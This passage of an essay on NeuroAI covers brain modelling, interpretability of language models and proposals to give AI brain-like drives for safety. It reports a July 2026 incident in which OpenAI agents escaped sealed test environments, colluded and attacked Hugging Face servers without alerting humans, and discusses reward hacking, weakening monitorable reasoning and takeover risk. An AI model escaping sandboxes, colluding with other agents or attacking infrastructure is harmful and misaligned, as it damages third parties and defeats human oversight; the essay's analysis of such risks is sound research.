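However, the pair that the penalty selects depends on an assumption about how heavily to penalise each weight. If the first weight were penalised four times as heavily as the second, the pair with the lowest total penalty would be about (1.4, 2.8) instead of (2, 2). Whittington and Dorrell concede that nobody knows exactly what the brain minimises, so a modeller who chooses the wrong penalty will get a unique but wrong answer.

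### How much biology the brain's explanation needs

Whittington and Dorrell conclude that a few biological details, combined with the right task, may be enough to find the brain's algorithm. They think cortical layers, local circuits and neuromodulators affect how neurons carry out an algorithm, but probably not which algorithm they use. They cite earlier successes with simple units, including models of the cerebellum and the theory that dopamine signals prediction errors. They argue that the kind of network matters more. On the same sequence-memory tasks, ordinary recurrent networks learned a method resembling one in the prefrontal cortex, while recurrent networks with a separate memory store learned one resembling the hippocampus's.

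*How to incorporate biological insights into network models and why it matters* (Bernáez Timón, Ekelmans and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model should include biological constraints such as known connectivity, reproduce recorded activity, and perform the animal's task. This is because a network that performs the task by a different mechanism can't be used to predict how behaviour will change if a certain type of synapse fails. For example, a model made only of excitatory neurons can't settle at realistic firing rates, so a model of how the cortex stays stable has to include inhibitory neurons.

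They also acknowledge that each added detail brings parameters that can obscure the mechanism of interest. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the question, so they disagree with Whittington and Dorrell less than it first seems. A model can leave out ion channels and still explain how an animal keeps track of its position, but it must include them to explain how a drug that blocks them works. Explaining the brain requires some biological constraints in either case, so the argument from understanding succeeds for this purpose.

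### Can prediction replace explanation?

Some neuroscientists hope to learn about the brain by training networks on recordings of it. They call the results foundation models, meaning large trained networks that others can adapt to new uses. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in this approach, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. The title of Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes a predictive model "Trained to Understand How the Human Brain Processes Complex Stimuli", which seems to equate prediction with understanding.

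On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether such models will also explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. A program could use a patient's headaches to predict that the symptoms will improve, but curing the headaches with Tylenol would not bring the symptoms back. Unlike a causal relation, a mere correlation may not hold when someone intervenes, so a scientist has to manipulate a system as well as observe it to find out which relations are causal.

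The main evidence for the optimists is that foundation models make good predictions outside their training data. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on neural activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. It needed little further training to work on new mice, and it predicted responses to moving dots and noise, which were not in the training films. An essay in The Transmitter argues that if a model trained on some animals works on others, neural activity must follow rules that all their brains share, much as writers share an alphabet and a grammar. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* applies Richard Sutton's lesson to neuroscience and urges laboratories to pool data and computing power, as astronomers do.

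But researchers can build a model that follows a rule without learning what the rule is. Nobody understands Wang's network or the brain it models, though the network is much easier to experiment on. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* therefore uses methods for interpreting networks to study a model of this kind. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and a colleague expect such models to transform neuroscience, but only if scientists better understand how the models work internally.

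A model can predict human behaviour well without having the right mechanism. Centaur, released in 2025, is a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did. But when Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its memory, they found that it could recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) separates functional models, which match what a mind does, from structural ones, which also match how it works. It argues that functional models have done little to advance the science of cognition.

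*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. That seems right, but much depends on what the model has to predict. The old Earth-centred system and Copernicus's Sun-centred one gave similar positions for the planets, but only Copernicus's allowed Venus to appear fully lit. In 1610, Galileo saw the full range of Venus's phases through a telescope, which ruled out the old system.

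Neuroscientists now look for cases where competing models of vision make different predictions. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described the method in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). People and networks all identify ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so those digits can't show which model best matches human vision. Researchers therefore create "controversial" images, which one model might classify as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. When Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this in 2020, a model that recognised digits by trying to reconstruct them predicted people's judgments best, ahead of networks that had only learned to label images. No model fully explained what people saw.

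Direct control of neurons is an even harder test. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) compares leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to create images meant to make neurons fire at precise levels, then showed the images to monkeys and recorded the responses. Some models controlled the neurons better than others, a difference that a brain alignment score based on ordinary photographs would not have shown.

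Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests using language models the way biologists use fruit flies. Language models were not built to explain the brain, but scientists can alter them and compare the results. For example, brain-tuning adjusts a trained model until its internal activity more closely matches recordings of people doing a natural task. Altering models is more promising than ranking finished ones, because a researcher can change one feature at a time and see whether the match improves.

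The November debate also concerned the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that a brain receives information only through its sense organs and acts only through muscles and other effectors, so the body's mechanics help determine what the brain does. An animal's movements also determine what it senses next. Brain recordings made while an animal watches a film capture little of this feedback, because the film stays the same however the animal moves. This is a serious omission for a model of walking or hunting, but much less so for a model of reading digits.

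Neuroscientists may not need to settle any of this. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) addresses what he calls the philosophical logic of NeuroAI and replies to a recent analysis of it that he thinks "gets it backwards". In philosophy, quietism means declining to offer a theory on a disputed question because the question does not need one. A quietist neuroscientist could stop asking whether a network "really" explains the visual cortex and instead ask which interventions' effects it predicts correctly. Much of the dispute over foundation models could proceed this way. The choice of interventions would still matter, because a model can predict the effects of easy ones correctly for the wrong reasons.

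### One example of intelligence

The human brain has spikes, sleep, dopamine and two hemispheres, but studying it alone can't show which of these intelligence in general requires. Biologists have the same problem with life. All known life on Earth uses nucleic acids to store its genes, but this alone doesn't show whether life requires them or merely happened to start that way. On this view, the closer engineers stay to the brain, the less they learn about intelligence, because they only reproduce the same example.

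Supporters of brain-inspired design reply that the brain is still the best available example of intelligence. It learns from little data, controls a body and keeps learning throughout its life, while the most capable artificial systems do only some of this. Crows, octopuses and bees also solve hard problems, with brains that differ greatly in size and layout, so a feature they all share is a better candidate for a general principle than one found only in people. But these animals all have neurons and all evolved to survive and reproduce, so comparing them can't show whether neurons are necessary for intelligence.

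Networks built without regard to biology help fill this gap. Large language models prove theorems without spikes or dendrites, so those features can't be necessary for that. Researchers can also use such networks to look for convergence between artificial systems and brains, as with temporal-difference learning and dopamine. They could not have made these comparisons if they had insisted on biological plausibility.

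Language models are not fully independent of brains, however, because they learn from text that people wrote, and a feature they share with people may come from that text. An artificial system that learned only from its own experience would be a better comparison.

Ganguli (2026) expects physics, neuroscience and AI to build a science of intelligence together, and expects AI to end up teaching the humans who created it. He draws on Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that large collections of simple parts follow laws as fundamental as those of the parts themselves. Physicists have found cases in which the parts hardly matter. Near a critical temperature, for example, certain magnets and ordinary fluids follow the same mathematical law, though their atoms have little in common. Nobody has yet shown that intelligence has laws of this kind, but if it does, researchers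 may find them by comparing very different systems and ignoring most of the biology. The scaling laws for language models are perhaps the closest example so far, but they describe how well a network predicts text, and intelligence involves more than that.

Studying the brain therefore helps us understand intelligence in general, but restricting artificial networks to what a brain could do would make the general principles harder to find.

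### Machines whose parts are all known

A third possible aim is to understand a particular trained network, such as a chatbot that millions of people use. Its developers know every weight and can record all its activity, repeat any experiment exactly and delete any unit. Developers still do not understand their models, so complete information about the parts is not enough.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much complete information about a system helps in understanding it. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check any conclusion. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and then analysed the simulated chip with neuroscience methods.

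First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not. But a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

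Other methods did little better. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron's activity varies with the angle of an edge, but these transistors had no direct role in brightness. Looking for patterns across all the transistors at once picked out some real signals, such as the chip's clock. None of the methods recovered how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

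A microprocessor is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. Losing one transistor can stop a chip, while brains keep working even though they lose neurons all the time. Experimenters also design animals' tasks to isolate one ability, which makes them better chosen than the three video games Jonas and Kording used. Even so, the study undermines part of the argument from understanding. Biological realism supplies the right object to study, but a perfect copy of a brain in a computer would leave scientists where Jonas and Kording began, able to see every part but not knowing what the parts do together.

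Trained networks are harder to understand than the chip in one respect, because nobody designed their internal organisation. Researchers have fully worked out some small ones, including networks that do clock arithmetic with angles, and have explained parts of larger ones. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the approximate size of the answer, another computes that the last digit is 5, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it did the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

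*Trading places* gives reasons to expect trouble. Two units may back each other up, so that deleting either changes nothing and only deleting both reveals what they do. In the worst case a researcher has to test every combination of units. A network with 300 units has

$$2^{300} \approx 2\times 10^{90}$$

combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and language models have millions of units. Real networks may be better organised than the worst case, but the same essay warns of illusions even in practice. An intervention can appear to locate a function in the wrong part of a network, and a simplified summary that fits a model's behaviour on familiar data can fail on new data.

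The leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This had proved difficult, and developers needed immediate help investigating misbehaviour and catching it during training and use. The team now puts more effort into methods that describe a model's thinking at a higher level, some of which translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these methods, but the methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

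One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many tokens. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might reveal the concept "Texas", although that word is in neither the question nor the answer, "Austin". Some tokens give very noisy tables that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by sorting the model's activity into clusters, computing a table for each cluster and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Revealing a step doesn't explain the mechanism behind it, but it is enough for many purposes.

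### Would a more brain-like network be easier to read?

Some brain-like restrictions do make networks easier to interpret. Non-negative activity and limited energy push each unit towards a single job, for the reason given by the example of the two neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried a related change on language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual nonlinearity with

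$$\phi(z) = z \odot \text{softmax}(z)$$

which makes strongly active units suppress weaker ones, somewhat as inhibition does between neighbouring neurons. For the inputs (4, 1, 1, 1) it gives about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). The share of units with an apparent meaning rose from about 35% to 60%, at little cost to performance. However, the researchers also found signs that the change made other features harder to see. A model has more concepts than units, so they can't all have a unit of their own.

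Greater realism in other respects would probably make networks harder to understand. Imitating a neuron with working dendrites can take a network of several layers, so each unit would be hard to understand on its own. With spikes, researchers would also have to track precise timing. If the network kept learning while in use, as a brain does, an explanation of its circuits could be out of date within days.

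A brain-like network might also lack the most readable part of today's models, the reasoning they write out before answering. That text is an incomplete guide to what a model is doing, and it is getting less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A recurrent network that did all its thinking in its internal state, as brains mostly do, would produce no such text.

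## Would AI be safer if its goals were built like the brain's drives?

Developers who can't fully explain how a model thinks might still be able to control what it tries to achieve. Some neuroscientists think engineers should learn how to do this from the brain's drives, which are built-in wants, such as hunger and the need for company, that determine what an animal learns to do. They think this approach applies even to networks whose architecture and learning rule aren't based on biology.

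Anthony Zador argues in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) that AI would be safer if its goals were built like the brain's drives. He starts with an accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their separate, supposedly sealed environments and began to communicate. About 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent first wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but dropped its objection when another urged it on. A few agents withdrew, and almost none tried to alert a human.

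Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Researchers could test for caring by altering the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes. The agents did act on other considerations, and METR, the independent evaluator that investigated, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

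Language models learn mostly from text, and a final round of training then rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. The Transmitter describes the result as a veneer that people can easily strip away. Zador contrasts this with the brain, where a few drives keep control over a much larger system. A language model also usually stops receiving the reward that shaped it once people are using it, whereas hunger influences an animal's decisions throughout its life.

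### Learning and steering

The most detailed account of how such control might work is *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its early outputs are useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals.

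A mouse's response to birds shows why a brain might need both. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is attacking, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience would probably die first. The genome can't attach the escape reflex to the visual cortex, because it's impossible to predict which cortical neurons will come to represent dark shapes. Instead, the Steering Subsystem has its own visual area, the superior colliculus, with an innate detector for these expanding shapes.

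The same division could explain how similar learning machinery produces different animals. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high status, just as one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on its reward. A list of drives would also be short enough to encode in the genome, whose limited capacity Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

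### Hunger, step by step

When the body is short of food, innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce growth and fertility, and dull pain.

The reward for food shrinks as the animal eats. Such a reward is homeostatic, meaning that it helps to keep some quantity near a set level. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a mathematical theory of these rewards in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In a simple version, a meal is worth the amount by which it reduces the animal's need:

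$$r = (h^{*}-h)^2 - (h^{*}-h')^2$$

Here $h^{*}$ is the set level, and $h$ and $h'$ are the animal's energy before and after the meal. If the set level is three meals and the animal starts at zero, the first meal gives a reward of $9-4=5$, the second 3 and the third 1. A fourth gives −1, so the animal does better by stopping at three.

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of cake, so it needs some way to respond to the cortex's concept. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Suppose one of them predicts eating from two groups of cortical neurons, one active for cake and the other for party music. It could adjust each group's weight by

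$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,x_i\Big(e - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the group is active and $e$ is 1 if the child eats. Let both weights start at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$. At a party the child hears music, sees cake and eats, so both weights rise to 0.5. When the child later hears the music without getting food, the music's weight falls to 0.25. If both experiences keep recurring, the weight for cake approaches 1 and the weight for music approaches zero. This is Rescorla and Wagner's conditioning rule applied to several signals, and the brain's own rule may differ.

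The thought of ordering a cake now produces a prediction of eating. If the person is hungry, the Steering Subsystem responds to that prediction with a positive signal, and the person is more likely to pursue the plan. If the person is full, the same prediction has little effect. The drive can therefore influence a plan to phone a bakery without representing bakeries or telephones.

*Social agency*, an essay on an Effective Altruism forum, objects that Byrnes's example of ordering a cake may not involve such planning. A person may simply have learned from others to associate hunger with ordering food. Hunger would still trigger the behaviour, but its form would come from other people, so knowing someone's drives would tell us less about what they will do.

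### Marblestone's "sweet lesson"

In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone builds on Byrnes's account. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but have explored training signals much less, and he expects neuroscience to help there. Brains could not learn directly from rewards for survival or reproduction, because those rewards would come too late. They instead have many intermediate rewards, including rewards for play and exploration.

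Songbirds provide some of his best evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is getting closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without changing it. This shows that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned and turn the reward on or off according to the situation, but not that the brain has Thought Assessors for friendship or shame.

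Other findings fit the theory more loosely. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain has many training signals. Researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as a sign that evolution built most of its specialised instructions there, but these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types anyway.

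He acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an AI much more intelligent than people.

### The 2024 roadmap

Zador and Marblestone were among the authors of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap led by Patrick Mineault. It evaluates eight proposals:

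- copying the robustness of sensory systems
- simulating brains together with bodies
- building biophysically detailed brain models
- developing better cognitive architectures
- fine-tuning AI on brain data
- training AI through an evolutionary curriculum
- inferring the brain's loss and reward functions
- using neuroscience methods to interpret networks

The proposal to infer the brain's rewards is closest to Zador's essay. Under it, engineers would identify human rewards, install the useful ones in AI, and leave out those behind aggression or power-seeking. The roadmap illustrates the benefit with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An AI with homeostatic drives would get less reward from each additional paperclip, so it would have less reason to continue.

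An AI with a limited goal can still behave in extreme ways. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain it had succeeded, and might use vast resources to keep checking. Hunger rarely leads animals to go to such lengths, partly because they have other drives and limited power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a related short-term measure: giving an AI things it wants that are easy to provide, so that it has less reason to misbehave. This might reduce reward hacking, in which an AI earns a reward without doing the intended task. But Redwood Research warns that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

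Finding the brain's reward function is also difficult. Dopamine cells seem to report a prediction error $\delta$, so rearranging the formula for temporal-difference learning gives

$$r_{t+1} = \delta_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

If the error is 0.2, the earlier value is 0.5, the later value is 0.6 and $\gamma=1$, the reward is 0.1. But researchers would have to measure the error and estimate both values, and different dopamine cells carry different signals. Inferring rewards from behaviour has a similar problem, because many reward functions can explain the same choices.

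Matching networks to brain activity hasn't solved this either. The roadmap cites a study that recorded the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. Networks trained to translate German into English predicted that activity as well as networks trained to predict the next word. The listeners were not translating German, so researchers can't identify the brain's objective from a good match.

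With the evolutionary curriculum, researchers would not have to find the rewards. Artificial agents would first learn to move and sense, then to deal with predators and rivals, and later to cooperate and use tools. The roadmap calls the intended result "AI domestication", by analogy with dogs, which can cooperate with people partly through social circuits that the two species share.

It also argues that intermediate waypoints would make the search easier. Finding one sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices could take $2^{20}$ attempts, about a million. Four known waypoints would divide the search into five stages of $2^4=16$ attempts, or 80 in all. This calculation holds only if researchers know the right waypoints and can recognise when an agent has reached them. A faster search would not in itself make AI safer, because the right waypoints would make a dangerous design just as easy to find.

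### Tests in artificial systems

Researchers have tested parts of the roadmap, but the clearest results concern perception. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), published before the roadmap, Zhe Li and colleagues trained image classifiers to represent similarities between pictures as a mouse's visual cortex does. These networks were more accurate on noisy images and on images altered to fool them. That supports using brain data to make AI robust, but the study did not test copying the brain's drives.

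Curiosity is the drive with the best evidence in artificial systems. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching scenes that a second network could not yet predict. The program beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game at which most earlier programs had done poorly because its rewards are rare. The result shows that a built-in drive can make AI more capable, but not that it makes AI safer.

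Curiosity can also go wrong. In another 2018 study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a program change the channel. The unpredictable pictures kept satisfying the program's curiosity and greatly slowed its progress towards the goal.

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether a drive could develop in a system too simple to reason. A controller with 20 parameters steered a simulated bacterium around a dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a reward for approaching food, although selection favoured those that stayed near it.

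When the bacterium had only outdated information about the food's location, the share of time it spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors, controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, but an evolving population learned the new arrangement.

In an easier version, selection instead produced a bacterium that exploited the setup. A constant backward push made it move too slowly to turn, which kept it just inside the feeding area without using its sensors. A hand-built controller that used the sensors performed better. The experiment supports the claim that a simple system can acquire a useful drive, but also shows that the drive may produce unintended behaviour. Shkolnikov proposes connecting such a drive to a language model that would do the reasoning, but did not test this. Zador's claim is about this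 untested case, in which a small set of wants controls a much larger system, so for AI it still rests on an analogy with animals.

Instructing a language model to behave homeostatically is not a reliable substitute for a built-in drive. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep quantities near target levels over many steps. The models often began well, but in some runs they later ignored the targets and increased one quantity without limit. These models are now old, and instructions in a prompt differ from a built-in drive, so newer or better-trained models might do well.

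### How human drives fail

The brain's drives lead people to do harm as well as good. As the roadmap concedes, humans fight wars and favour their own groups, so engineers would have to choose which drives to copy. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that our knowledge of natural intelligence should also inform how safe we expect AGI to be.

Hunger can still influence behaviour in new surroundings, but in ways that harm the person. The reward for food never switches off completely, because the body can store fat. The roadmap notes that some researchers blame this for obesity now that rich food is easy to get.

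Its control is also incomplete. Hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for political causes. Byrnes could reply that other innate drives, such as loyalty, outweighed their hunger, but then an engineer would have to predict the balance among many drives. People also take drugs such as semaglutide to weaken their own appetite. An AI that could alter its own reward, or the sensors used to compute it, might likewise disable a drive that its developers relied on.

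*Value loading in the human brain*, an early version of Byrnes's account of how drives lead to plans, includes a reply that questions whether robots should have homeostatic drives at all. A robot that wants to recharge for its own sake has a goal that could conflict with its supervisor's. It would be safer for a robot to recharge only because it needs power to do what people have asked.

Social instincts look more promising than hunger, but people can be highly intelligent without the usual ones. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about ethics but are not motivated by ethics. This example illustrates Zador's distinction between knowing and caring. It also suggests that developers could build a very capable AI without discovering how compassion works.

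### Byrnes's warning about brain-like AI

For this reason Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be dangerous by default. To make the system intelligent, developers would need to copy the cortex's learning algorithm and perhaps a curiosity drive, but not altruism, and nobody yet knows how the brain produces altruism. They would probably add rewards for whatever they wanted done, such as increasing a bank balance. That reward would work well until the AI became capable enough to raise the balance by hacking the bank.

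Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur with a similar two-part view of the brain, is less worried because the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes answers that a useful AGI would also need a Steering Subsystem, so a safe cortex would not be enough to show that the AGI is safe.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) writes that his main concern has not changed since 2019. He believes that the cortex uses a learning algorithm more powerful than language models. In his 2025 *Foom & Doom* essays, he argues that a small team might turn such an algorithm into superintelligence very quickly, with little computing power. He also argues there that language models get much of their behaviour by imitating human text, which gives them some human habits without anyone having to design a reward for each one. A brain-like AI would depend far more on its reward function, so a mistake there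 would do more harm.

This argument is also untested, since nobody has built such a system. Language models have so far improved without an algorithm like the one Byrnes describes, and Marblestone accepts that if they can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) doubts that safety requires human-like wants, because an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The Hugging Face incident shows that current training does not ensure this, but it doesn't show that brain-like drives would do better. An experiment could give otherwise identical agents either a built-in drive or ordinary safety training, then test whether they still refuse to take harmful actions when other agents urge them to.
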